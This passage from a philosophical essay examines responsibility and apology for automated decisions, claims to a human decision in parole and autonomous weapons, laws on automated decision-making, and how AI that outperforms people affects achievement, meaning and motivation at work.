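The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but if he shrugged and drove on as if he had merely witnessed the accident, they would think something was wrong with him. He can visit the parents or help with the funeral without admitting fault. Someone at the bank could likewise find out why the program refused the woman with the new phone number, and apologise to her for what the bank had done. A program could write the apology, but it would have no connection to the harm that it could acknowledge.

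People can also take responsibility just for show. An executive may apologise eloquently and change nothing, or a company may send a junior employee to face the public's anger. An institution's apology is worth more when the person giving it can open the records, change the system and pay for the damage.

A company could employ a "responsible officer" to approve 40,000 automated decisions in an eight-hour day, which would give him 0.72 seconds for each. His signature would satisfy a rule that a human must answer for every decision, and no program could take his job because the rule requires a person. But the job would be worthless to the people the decisions affect. It would also be bad for him, because he would be a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for decisions he had no time to examine. A role isn't worth having just because only people can fill it.

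His position would be different if he were responsible for the system rather than for each decision. He could investigate complaints, inspect samples, stop the program and refuse to restart it until he was satisfied. People could then fairly blame him if he neglected those tasks, and he would have to accept that risk to have a say. P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that resenting someone's conduct and expecting better of her are part of treating her as a participant in human relationships. People who never had to answer for anything would avoid blame, but they would also lose some of their standing as participants.

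Answering for a decision, with the power to change it, is therefore a role worth having, even when software makes better decisions than people do. It won't occupy many people. In Sydney, one executive answered for a system that had run billions of times, and a bank could let software decide every loan while a handful of directors answered for the results. A future AI may also be able to take on the role, if it can understand a complaint, care about the harm and change its conduct because of it. Until then, the bank can automate the decision about the woman's loan, but someone there with the power to change it still has to speak to her.

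## Being judged by a person: whether anyone is owed a human decision

When someone at the bank explains a refusal, the program has already made the decision. Some philosophers think that when the stakes are high enough, people are entitled to have a person make the decision, not just explain it.

Suppose two women have each served eight years for armed robbery and apply for parole. A judge reads the first woman's file, listens to her for twenty minutes and turns her down because he thinks she would probably reoffend. In the next county, software turns the second woman down for the same reason. Its predictions are more accurate than the judge's, its explanation is just as clear, and the county takes responsibility for any mistakes it makes. If the second woman has a complaint that the first doesn't, it can't be about accuracy, the explanation she got or who is responsible.

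### The argument from recognition

The second woman does have such a complaint, as Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026). The argument relies on *recognition respect*, Darwall's 1977 term for the respect people are entitled to simply because they are persons. A judge may have a low opinion of a robber's character and still owe her this kind of respect. Susienka thinks he shows it by bearing the moral weight of his decision, which means endorsing it as his own while aware of what it will do to this particular woman's life. The argument can be set out in four steps:

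1. Whoever makes a grave decision about a person must recognise her as someone whose life is at stake.
2. To do this, the decision-maker must be able to grasp what the decision means to her, to be moved by her appeal and to show mercy.
3. Software can't do these things.
4. So leaving a grave decision to software wrongs the person it is about, even if the decision is correct.

Suppose the first woman has an eleven-year-old daughter. The judge can imagine what it is like to miss a child's adolescence, because he also has people he could lose. Susienka calls this shared vulnerability and thinks compassion comes from it. Hearing about the daughter may not change the judge's estimate of the risk, but it may make him care more about the woman's release.

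Susienka also thinks that judges lose something when they hand over such decisions. A judge who has to sentence a shoplifter to twenty years may start to doubt the law that requires it. If software sets the sentence, nobody has to face the shoplifter, and a bad law may last longer.

Another complaint is that software judges a person by what other people did. Susienka's *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) contrasts algorithmic decisions with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea of *natality*, the human power to begin something new. A prisoner who applies for parole asks the court to believe that she will live differently, while a program trained on past prisoners relies on how people like her behaved. Susienka even claims that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, but a patient who learns that one surgeon loses 2% of his patients and another loses 20% has learned something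 about her own operation. Judges also rely on what past prisoners did, only less systematically. A better complaint is that a risk score leaves out most of the prisoner's life, though a newer program could read every letter she wrote in prison.

### Whether mercy needs a person

Seneca, writing for the young emperor Nero, described mercy as the leniency of a superior towards an inferior in fixing a punishment. Jeffrie Murphy raised a problem for mercy in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton. A judge might release a prisoner early because her daughter is dying. If a dying child is a good reason for early release, every prisoner with a dying child should get it, so the judge has only done justice, and legislators could write the rule into software. If it isn't a good reason, he has been unfair to the prisoners he kept in prison, and nobody should follow such a rule.

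One answer is that some reasons permit leniency without requiring it. A man who is owed £500 may forgive the debt because the borrower is ill, and other borrowers can't demand the same. But a judge acts for the public, so he has less freedom than a creditor to be lenient.

Martha Nussbaum offers a different account in *Equity and Mercy* (1993). She compares a merciful judge to the reader of a novel, who follows the wrongdoer's whole life and sees the difficulties in it. No legislature could list in advance everything that might matter in such a story. This was a good reason to prefer judges when software worked from a form with thirty boxes, but it is a weaker reason now that a language model can read the whole story too.

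Leniency is merciful because of the attitude behind it, and it isn't obvious that the model can supply that attitude. A judge who shows a prisoner mercy could have punished her but holds back out of concern for her. A program that takes six months off her sentence because her child is dying may get her home just as soon, but nobody has had mercy on her. A person's involvement is therefore part of what makes an act merciful, as it is part of what makes an apology.

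Most prisoners would still rather be released earlier by a program than kept in prison by a sympathetic judge. People also show mercy unevenly. In 2011, Dafna Linzer and Jennifer LaFleur of the news organisation ProPublica found that white applicants for American presidential pardons were nearly four times as likely to succeed as minority applicants. Officials who respond to people whose place they can easily imagine being in will tend to favour people like themselves.

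### Officials who do not listen

Real officials often do none of what the argument describes. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger and colleagues studied 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges, who spent about six minutes on each case. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a meal break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard did not dispute that the hearings were short, but they replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in each session, so hunger may have had little to do with the pattern.

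Software can also reduce the time people spend on each decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool reads the hearing transcript and recommends a result, and a human referee signs the ruling if he agrees. If he disagrees, he has to revise the document and the department investigates the discrepancy, which gives him a good reason to agree.

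Susienka holds that a decision-maker must actually recognise the person being judged, not merely be capable of it, and doubts that having someone check an AI's output protects anyone's dignity. If being capable were enough, the Nevada referee would give claimants all they are owed because he could have thought about them, and the right to a human decision would be worthless. But if actual recognition is required, many human decision-makers already wrong the people they judge, and a prisoner whose judge never looks up from the file loses little when software replaces the judge.

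The inattentive judge still differs from the software because the judge has failed in a duty. The prisoner can complain that the judge didn't listen, and a higher court can order another hearing. When the county uses software, it has arranged for nobody ever to listen. The obvious remedy for bad listening is longer hearings, which may take less extra time than people expect. Giving 1,000 prisoners twenty minutes each instead of six takes 233 extra hours, or about six weeks of one judge's working time.

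### Accuracy as a form of respect

A prisoner may feel that getting the decision right is the best way to respect her. Suppose that in 1,000 parole cases, judges keep 150 people in prison who would have committed no further crimes, while software would keep only 100 such people without releasing more who would reoffend. If each of the other 50 serves two more years, a right to a human judge adds 100 years in prison between them. Nobody could identify those 50 people, so none of them could complain in person, but their loss is as real as the second woman's.

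Flint, Michigan, gave up this kind of accuracy when, under pressure from residents, it stopped using a machine-learning tool to find dangerous water pipes. Alexis Madrigal reported in *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) that workers found such pipes at about 70% of the homes they checked in 2017 and about 15% in 2018. The case doesn't test the recognition argument, because the decisions were about pipes rather than people, but it shows how much accuracy can be lost when people prefer human judgement.

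Letting prisoners choose would avoid imposing that disadvantage on anyone who doesn't want a human judge. Susienka accepts that someone from a group the courts have treated badly might prefer an AI. But prisoners would probably choose whichever they expected to be more lenient, and the victims of those who reoffended would get no choice.

### Software that hears appeals

The claim that software can't be moved by an appeal has become harder to defend. The second woman would get a better hearing from three hours with a language model than from six minutes with a tired judge. The model could ask about her daughter, notice that the prison had recorded someone else's assault in her file, and change its recommendation.

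People seem to value such hearings. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran two experiments in which people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human judge's proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision people could interpret. The preference for human judges appeared to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the judge understood the person's perspective. If so, many people who prefer a human judge don't share Susienka's reason, and may change their minds as software improves.

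*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, gives the argument more support. People who described a difficult experience felt more heard after a reply from an AI than after one from another person, but those who believed a reply came from an AI felt less heard. They apparently wanted the reply both to show understanding and to come from someone who had understood them.

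Neither experiment settles whether anything matters to a language model. A model that reverses its recommendation because of the daughter has responded to a reason, but it could do so without anything mattering to it, just as a thermostat responds to cold without minding it. If future systems do come to care about people, the third step of the argument will fail. Susienka would still ask whether people should hand over to them a duty that people owe one another. A father might ask the same question before sending an affectionate and competent nanny to his daughter's wedding in his place.

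### Huq's case against the right

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) considers four grounds for a right to have a person make government decisions, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right. The first is that human decisions might be more accurate overall. The second is that people might have an interest in taking part in decisions and in giving and receiving reasons. The third is that machine decisions might be badly reasoned or fail to treat people as individuals. The fourth is that machine decisions might harm society more widely, for example by shifting power.

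He also thinks the contrast between human and machine decisions is less sharp than it looks. People choose what a program should predict, which data it learns from and how much risk is too much, so the dispute is about when they take part. In the second woman's case, they took part months before she applied. Susienka considers this timing crucial because none of those people had heard of the woman.

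Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A program is calibrated in the statistical sense if, for example, about 30 of every 100 prisoners it gives a 30% chance of reoffending go on to reoffend. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses his approach and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, doubt that human failings justify using machines. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual comparison of human and machine errors leaves out.

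Huq makes two exceptions. Governments should not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, or where a decision involves "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". A parole board, for example, may have to predict whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend, but it may also have to make a moral judgment about whether she has been punished enough. Given the second exception, Huq and Susienka could agree that a person should make that moral judgment. They disagree about serious decisions that depend almost entirely on a forecast.

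A court could meet both concerns by dividing the work. Software would estimate the risk and recommend whether to release a prisoner. A judge who had heard her could release her against that recommendation, but could not keep her in prison if the software recommended release. This would allow for mercy, which only ever makes a punishment lighter, and would stop a judge's dislike of a prisoner from keeping her in prison for another two years. Some of the prisoners he released would commit crimes, so the public would have to decide how much crime it would accept for the sake of mercy.

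### Killing by machine

Autonomous weapons are the hardest case because the people they kill can't appeal. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that once a person activates such a weapon, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a stored description of a target. The person may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The United Nations expert group GGE on LAWS likewise bases a draft definition in its *Rolling text* (2025) on whether a system can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

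The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to a machine. He held that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether it is justified in that case. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on these weapons, writing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. This is the most extreme form of Susienka's point about vulnerability, because a machine that can't die doesn't understand what it is taking away.

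George Orwell's experience as a volunteer in the Spanish Civil War illustrates what an autonomous weapon would lack. He had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he didn't shoot because he now saw the man as a fellow creature rather than a fascist. A weapon could follow a rule against shooting men who are holding up their trousers, but only if someone had thought to include that rule.

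Critics reply that victims are no better off when a person, rather than a machine, chose to kill them. Dieter Birnbacher argued in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016) that it makes no difference to a victim whether a bomb comes from a crewed aircraft or an autonomous one. Gunners who shell a position ten miles away never see the people they kill, and few have a chance to spare an enemy as Orwell did. Heyns himself acknowledged that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or spite, and that they do not rape.

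The reply succeeds against the claim that being killed by a machine is worse for the victim, but it doesn't refute Asaro, whose claim is about what people may do to one another. As Weizenbaum's comparison with coin-tossing suggested, a decision can wrong someone even when the result is correct. Still, the comparison with shelling shows that war already involves very little deliberation about individuals. Asaro can answer that somebody at least decided to shell that position, though that decision involves much less recognition of the individual than Susienka wants for a prisoner.

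If autonomous weapons killed 80 civilians where soldiers would have killed 100, banning them on grounds of dignity would lead to 20 more deaths, and those 20 people also have a claim to respect. No reliable evidence shows that the weapons would reduce civilian deaths. The usual practical objections, that the weapons are unpredictable and that armed groups could get hold of them, don't depend on dignity and may be enough to justify strict limits.

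The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies on both kinds of objection. According to Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, called the targeting of human beings by machines a moral line that nobody should cross. The ICRC would also prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects. Droege said the aim was not to ban every autonomous weapon, and the ICRC would restrict the rest.

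Governments discussed such limits in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, at a conference held every five years to review the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged them to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed opening negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block an agreement.

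The outcome was slightly more than a decision to keep talking, because the expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call to negotiate one in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. Until governments agree on something, the general laws of war apply. They require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but no treaty requires a person to choose each target.

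### What the law protects

The right to a human decision is further advanced in civilian life. France restricted automated judgements of people's behaviour in 1978. *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of the right, though many of these endorsements are only guidelines.

The best-known binding rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, software may decide first,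 but the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under official guidance, a meaningful review by a person takes a decision outside the article, but as Huq points out, the regulation doesn't explain how to judge the quality of the review. An organisation might therefore avoid the rule by adding a reviewer like the Nevada referee.

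In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decisions. If the court had agreed, the applicant might have had no one to challenge, since the bank could say that its own staff had decided and that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court considered the score's actual influence rather than who formally made the decision, so an output labelled a recommendation can count as a decision in law.

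Lawmakers are also loosening these rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions, provided people can contest them and have a human intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, including the self-employed, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a driver loses her account, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

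The directive also requires platforms to give the staff who oversee their systems the training and authority to override them, and to protect those staff from dismissal for doing so. That makes it more likely that a person really decides, although a manager could still approve the system's decisions without examining them. The rule doesn't cover warehouses whose workers are ordinary employees, however closely software directs them.

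California adopted a law on dismissal by AI alone in September 2026, less than a year after its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work. A rule against dismissing people by AI *alone* has the same weakness as Article 22, because an employer may be able to comply by having a manager approve the software's recommendation. If a worker has been late because her child is in hospital, the manager's review helps her only if he asks why she was late and can let her keep her job.

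## Achievement and meaning when the machine does it better

Keeping a job doesn't guarantee that it will still be worth doing well. Suppose a translator spent fifteen years learning to translate Hungarian poetry into English. Her publisher now pays her the same salary to check the drafts of an AI that translates better than she does. Nobody has treated her unfairly, and readers get better books, but the translations are no longer her achievement. If translating was what she cared about most, her life may have lost some of its meaning.

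### Achievement and meaning

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that every achievement consists of a process and a product, such as climbing a mountain and reaching the top. The process must be difficult, which for Bradford means that it takes intense effort. Tying one's shoelaces is usually too easy to be an achievement, though it could be one for somebody relearning to use his hands after a stroke. The process must also *competently cause* the product, so the person has to understand well enough how her actions bring it about. A man who wins the lottery after thirty years of buying tickets fails this condition, because nothing he knew or did made his numbers come up.

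Bradford thinks difficult achievements are valuable partly because they exercise a person's will and reason, so climbing a mountain can be worthwhile even if it produces nothing useful. A valuable product, such as a vaccine, makes the achievement greater.

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that a life is meaningful to the extent that a person is actively engaged in something that she loves and that has objective worth, meaning its value doesn't depend only on her liking it. Neither a bored accountant at a cancer charity nor someone who passionately copies out *War and Peace* by hand meets both conditions, because the accountant doesn't love the work and the copying isn't worth much. Wolf admits that she has no theory of which things have objective worth.

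This definition doesn't require a person to be the best at what she does or to make the important decisions. On a ward where software chooses every treatment, a nurse who is devoted to her patients can still have a meaningful life. But she has to do something for them, and the translator who clicks "approve" is barely engaged with the poems. In an earlier essay, *The Meanings of Lives* (2007), Wolf also required some degree of success. She described a scientist whose life's work becomes useless when somebody else announces a medical breakthrough a few weeks before he would have reached it, and AI could put many scientists in that position at once.

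### The achievement gap

Danaher, who argued that automation would make people passive, has made a related argument about work with the philosopher Sven Nyholm. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, judge achievements by the value of the output, the person's contribution to it, what she committed to it, and whether she acted voluntarily. Commitment includes time and training as well as effort, so a professional's marathon isn't a lesser achievement than a beginner's just because she finds it easier. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

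1. A person achieves less at work if her output is less valuable, if she contributes less to it, or if she commits less to it.
2. Automation tends to reduce all three for the people who work alongside machines.
3. So automation tends to reduce what they can achieve at work.
4. Achievement is an important part of meaningful work, so automation makes meaningful work harder to find.

The second premise is clearest for people who maintain machines or follow their instructions. Danaher and Nyholm compare maintenance workers to a touring musician's road crew, who are necessary to the concert but don't perform it. An Amazon picker who follows a route planned by software has lost the chance to plan it herself. People who design what the machines make keep more of the credit, but few such jobs exist. Even the designers lose credit when a system learns for itself. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned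 to play the board game Go better than any human, and its programmers didn't work out its winning moves.

Danaher and Nyholm call the result an *achievement gap*, in which nobody deserves praise for a good outcome. They present it as the reverse of a responsibility gap.

Tigard, who denied that there were responsibility gaps, objected to this comparison too. He accepted that automation may make work less meaningful, but argued in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* that the claim that it creates achievement gaps rests on conceptual ambiguities. The two cases differ in at least one important way. The woman whose bank wrongly refused her a loan needs somebody to answer for it, but a patient cured by a drug that no human discovered has no complaint. The only people who might lose out are the chemists who would have liked to discover it.

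Another reply, in Scripter's *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak claim that automation may create some achievement gaps from the strong claim that it may reduce opportunities for achievement overall. Photography took work from portrait painters but also made it possible to be a great photographer. Examples of pickers and drivers support only the weak claim. Supporting the strong claim also requires estimating what people will be able to achieve with the new machines, and the claim becomes more plausible if software can also do the new jobs better than people.

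### A proof found by software

Suppose a mathematician spends six years trying to prove a conjecture, then gives it to an AI system that produces a correct forty-page proof overnight. The theorem is as valuable as if she had proved it, and she acted voluntarily. But she contributed only the question, which took a minute to ask. Her six years of work were a real commitment but didn't produce the proof. By Bradford's definition, the proof isn't her achievement, because getting it wasn't difficult and she didn't know how the system would do it.

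She could deserve more credit if she had contributed in other ways. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour. The computer did most of the labour, checking far more cases than they could have checked by hand, but the proof is theirs because they had worked out which cases to check and why those were enough.

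The credit a person deserves for work shared with a machine depends on how difficult each part was, as well as how much each contributed. Suppose a mathematician found eighteen of the twenty steps in a proof and an AI found the other two. If nobody had been able to find those two steps for a century, she deserves much less than 90% of the credit.

She could also spend the next year working through the AI's proof until she understands it. That would be difficult, and she would reach the understanding through her own competence, so it would count as an achievement. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that his profession's real aim was to help people understand mathematics, and that proofs were a means to this. If he was right, an AI that proves every theorem leaves much of the work undone. The AI might also explain the proofs to students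 better than she can, which would make her understanding less useful to others, although nobody else could understand the proof for her.

### Games

The mathematician might instead refuse to use AI and keep looking for a proof herself. The philosopher Bernard Suits would say she had turned mathematics into a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

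His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates. A golfer has a *prelusory goal*, a result describable without mentioning the game, here a ball in the hole. She uses the *lusory means*, the ones the rules allow, so she hits the ball with a club. The *constitutive rules* forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. She also has the *lusory attitude*, accepting these rules because they make the game possible. Without this attitude she wouldn't be playing. A postman who walks around a field because the farmer has forbidden him to cross it also accepts a less efficient route, but he doesn't do so for the sake of the walk, so he isn't playing a game.

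Suits imagines a utopia where machines supply everything people want, including the answers to all scientific questions. He argues that the only thing left to do would be to play games. Anyone who built a house by hand would be playing at carpentry, since he could have had one at once. A scientist who worked out an answer instead of looking it up would be treating research like a crossword. Games preserve what Bradford values in achievement, because players can make them as difficult as they like and need skill to win.

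Suits also describes how his utopia could go wrong. Some of its inhabitants realise that they have only been playing games and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better and that solved problems need solving again. Eventually they ban the machines, and everyone comes to believe the work is necessary.

Their unhappiness makes sense because an obstacle people choose for themselves can be as difficult as meeting a real need, but overcoming it isn't as important. People can turn their work into a game only if nobody else depends on the result. A climber and a mountain rescuer may take the same route with the same skill, but an injured man is waiting for the rescuer. If a helicopter can reach him sooner, a rescuer who insists on climbing puts him at risk for the sake of the challenge. Similarly, a surgeon shouldn't ignore better software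 just because she enjoys operating without it.

### Go after AlphaGo

A better machine can matter even in a game, where players have already chosen to do something unnecessary. It mattered to Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go player who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in March 2016, and he announced his retirement in November 2019. Danaher and Nyholm report him as saying that he would not be at the top even if he became the number one. Lee had wanted to be the best at Go, and being the best human was not enough for him. Runners don't seem to feel this way about cars, perhaps because a car doesn't run, whereas AlphaGo played the same game as Lee by the same rules.

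Other professionals kept playing, and they improved. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 of each game. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human player, to estimate a player's chance of winning after her own move and after the program's preferred move. If those chances were 47% and 50%, her move scored 97 out of 100.

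The quality of play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. *Novel* moves, the first in each game to depart from every earlier recorded game, improved by about 1.1 points, and all other moves improved by about 0.6. Novel moves went from being 0.6 points worse than other moves to 0.1 points worse. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.6 points a move means that she gives away about 18 percentage points less of her chance of winning.

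Players do not seem to have improved simply by memorising the AI's moves. When Shin and colleagues left out the 40% of human moves that matched the program's choice, they found that the rest had also improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21.

The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement. The best evidence that it did comes from South Korean players in the army, who had no access to the new programs. According to *Computers and chess masters*, these players didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

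Other studies suggest that AlphaGo was less revolutionary. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depended on one another. This dependence has increased in professional games, but the increase began around 2008, when earlier, weaker programs were appearing, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that AI disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly. Players could still have kept their usual openings and played better later in the game. Researchers also use a program to rate people who train with similar programs, so some of the measured improvement may only be a closer resemblance to AI.

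A professional player who has studied with a program still has to find her own moves in a tournament, where the rules forbid her to consult it. Her wins are as much her achievement as if she had learned from a human teacher. A translator has no such rule to protect her, and her publisher would be foolish to ban such programs if readers only wanted the best translation.

### Bostrom's solved world

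In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. He distinguishes two degrees of uselessness. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In *deep redundancy*, these activities also lose their practical purpose. People could still go jogging, but a drug would keep them fit without it. A change to the brain would teach them Italian overnight, and a machine would be better at bringing up children.

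Bostrom describes five sources of value that would remain even then:

- *Hedonic valence* is how good life feels.
- *Experience texture* is the richness of what people experience, such as close attention to something beautiful.
- *Autotelic activity* is activity that people engage in for its own sake.
- *Artificial purpose* comes from goals that people adopt, or give one another, in order to have something to pursue.
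- *Sociocultural entanglement* comes from traditions, relationships and other people's wishes, which can give a particular person something to do.

Pleasure and rich experience require no achievement. Someone could have both while lying on a sofa, and many people would call that a pleasant life but not a meaningful one. Wolf's definition of meaning supports that judgment because it requires active engagement. Activities done for their own sake and artificial purposes keep people active, but nothing important depends on them, which is also the weakness of Suits's games.

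Other people's wishes can give someone a purpose that wasn't invented to pass the time. If a dying woman asks her grandson to sing at her funeral, a better singer can't take his place, because she asked for him. The request has to be sincere, though. A man who asks his bored brother to knit him a scarf just to keep him busy has only invented a task for him. Bostrom's last source of value therefore depends on people caring who does things for them.

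Deep redundancy also requires technology that doesn't exist and may never, and Bostrom presents it as a thought experiment. The first kind of redundancy is a more practical concern, and it would leave most hobbies and family life with their ordinary purposes.

### Relationships and care

People care most about who does something when they love that person. In *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976), the philosopher Michael Stocker imagined a hospital patient whose friend visits him. The patient is delighted until he learns that the friend came only out of duty. He wanted company, but he also wanted to matter to his friend. A robot that was better at conversation could keep him company without meeting his need to matter to his friend.

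Here people can have something worthwhile to do without choosing an obstacle. A girl who wants her father to take an interest in her has a real need, which he didn't create to give himself a purpose. His role is constitutive because she needs the interest to be his, just as the sister who is owed an apology needs it to come from her brother. If he loves his daughter, his role also meets Wolf's conditions for meaning, since she is surely worth loving.

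One objection is that much of caring for people consists of tasks anybody could do. An old man may need someone to lift him, wash him and check his pills. He may prefer a machine for the washing because he would be embarrassed if his son did it. If the machine takes over these jobs, the son can spend the afternoon talking to him. But families often talk while doing something else. A father who no longer cooks, drives his daughter to school or helps with her homework will have to find other occasions to learn what is worrying her.

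Doing these things by hand when a machine could do them better can turn them into gifts. A father's homemade birthday cake may be worse than one from a shop, but his daughter may like it more because he made it. If she has a high fever, though, he shouldn't rely on his own diagnosis when software would give a better one, even if caring for her himself would bring them closer. Like the mountain rescuer, he may choose the harder way only when it doesn't harm the person he is helping.

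A more troubling objection is that people may come to accept imitations. Lonely people can already find an AI's replies comforting, and a widow with no family may be better off with an AI companion than with nobody. But if she wrongly believes that it loves her, she is missing something even if she never finds out. Wolf's earlier essay includes a woman who has built her life around a relationship that turns out to be a fraud. Relationships can therefore give people a role that better software doesn't remove, but many people have no one to care about.

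### Motivation after working with AI

Working with AI may make ordinary tasks less satisfying long before anyone reaches a solved world. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in four online experiments with 3,562 people, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Participants did two tasks in a row, with or without AI. The tasks included writing Facebook posts, brainstorming ideas and drafting emails, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*.

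AI improved people's work while they were using it, but the benefit didn't carry over to a second task that they did alone. People who went from working with AI to working alone felt more in control but found the work less interesting. Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, reports that their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that their solo work was sometimes slightly worse than that of people who had never used AI.

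The experiments gave short tasks to online participants, who had little reason to care about the Facebook posts. The drop in motivation may be a contrast effect, like the annoyance of doing long division after using a calculator, and could fade within an hour. The experiments can't show whether a translator who has worked with AI for a year enjoys her job less.

How people use AI also seems to matter. beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness* describes an experiment with 269 people and a survey of 270 that linked relying on AI to a weaker sense that the work was one's own and had meaning. Active collaboration reduced the effect. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that leaving people out of the early, creative part of a writing task can lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work, perhaps especially for good writers.

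But doing more of the work isn't always better for people. *Too much, too little, or just right?* reports two experiments in which people had greater *eudaimonic* well-being (by their own report, and concerning purpose and personal growth more than pleasure) when they shared control with an AI than when either did most of the work. Danaher and Nyholm's argument suggests that people achieve less as the machine contributes more, but they may not feel the loss until the machine has taken over the part they cared about.

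### What people would keep for themselves

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would give to an AI that could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

People were most willing to delegate travel tasks, which averaged 2.40, and communication, which averaged 2.37. Creative work averaged 1.93. Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51, and in 32% of these cases people wanted the AI to do none of the task. Some tasks in this last group would make little sense if software did them alone. One was keeping a journal to understand one's own feelings, and a journal can't help much with that if someone else writes it.

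People who worried that automating a task would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate less of it, but trust in the AI was a much better predictor. After adjusting for other factors, Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with a desired level of automation 0.08 lower, while each extra point of trust on a similar scale was associated with a level 0.47 higher.

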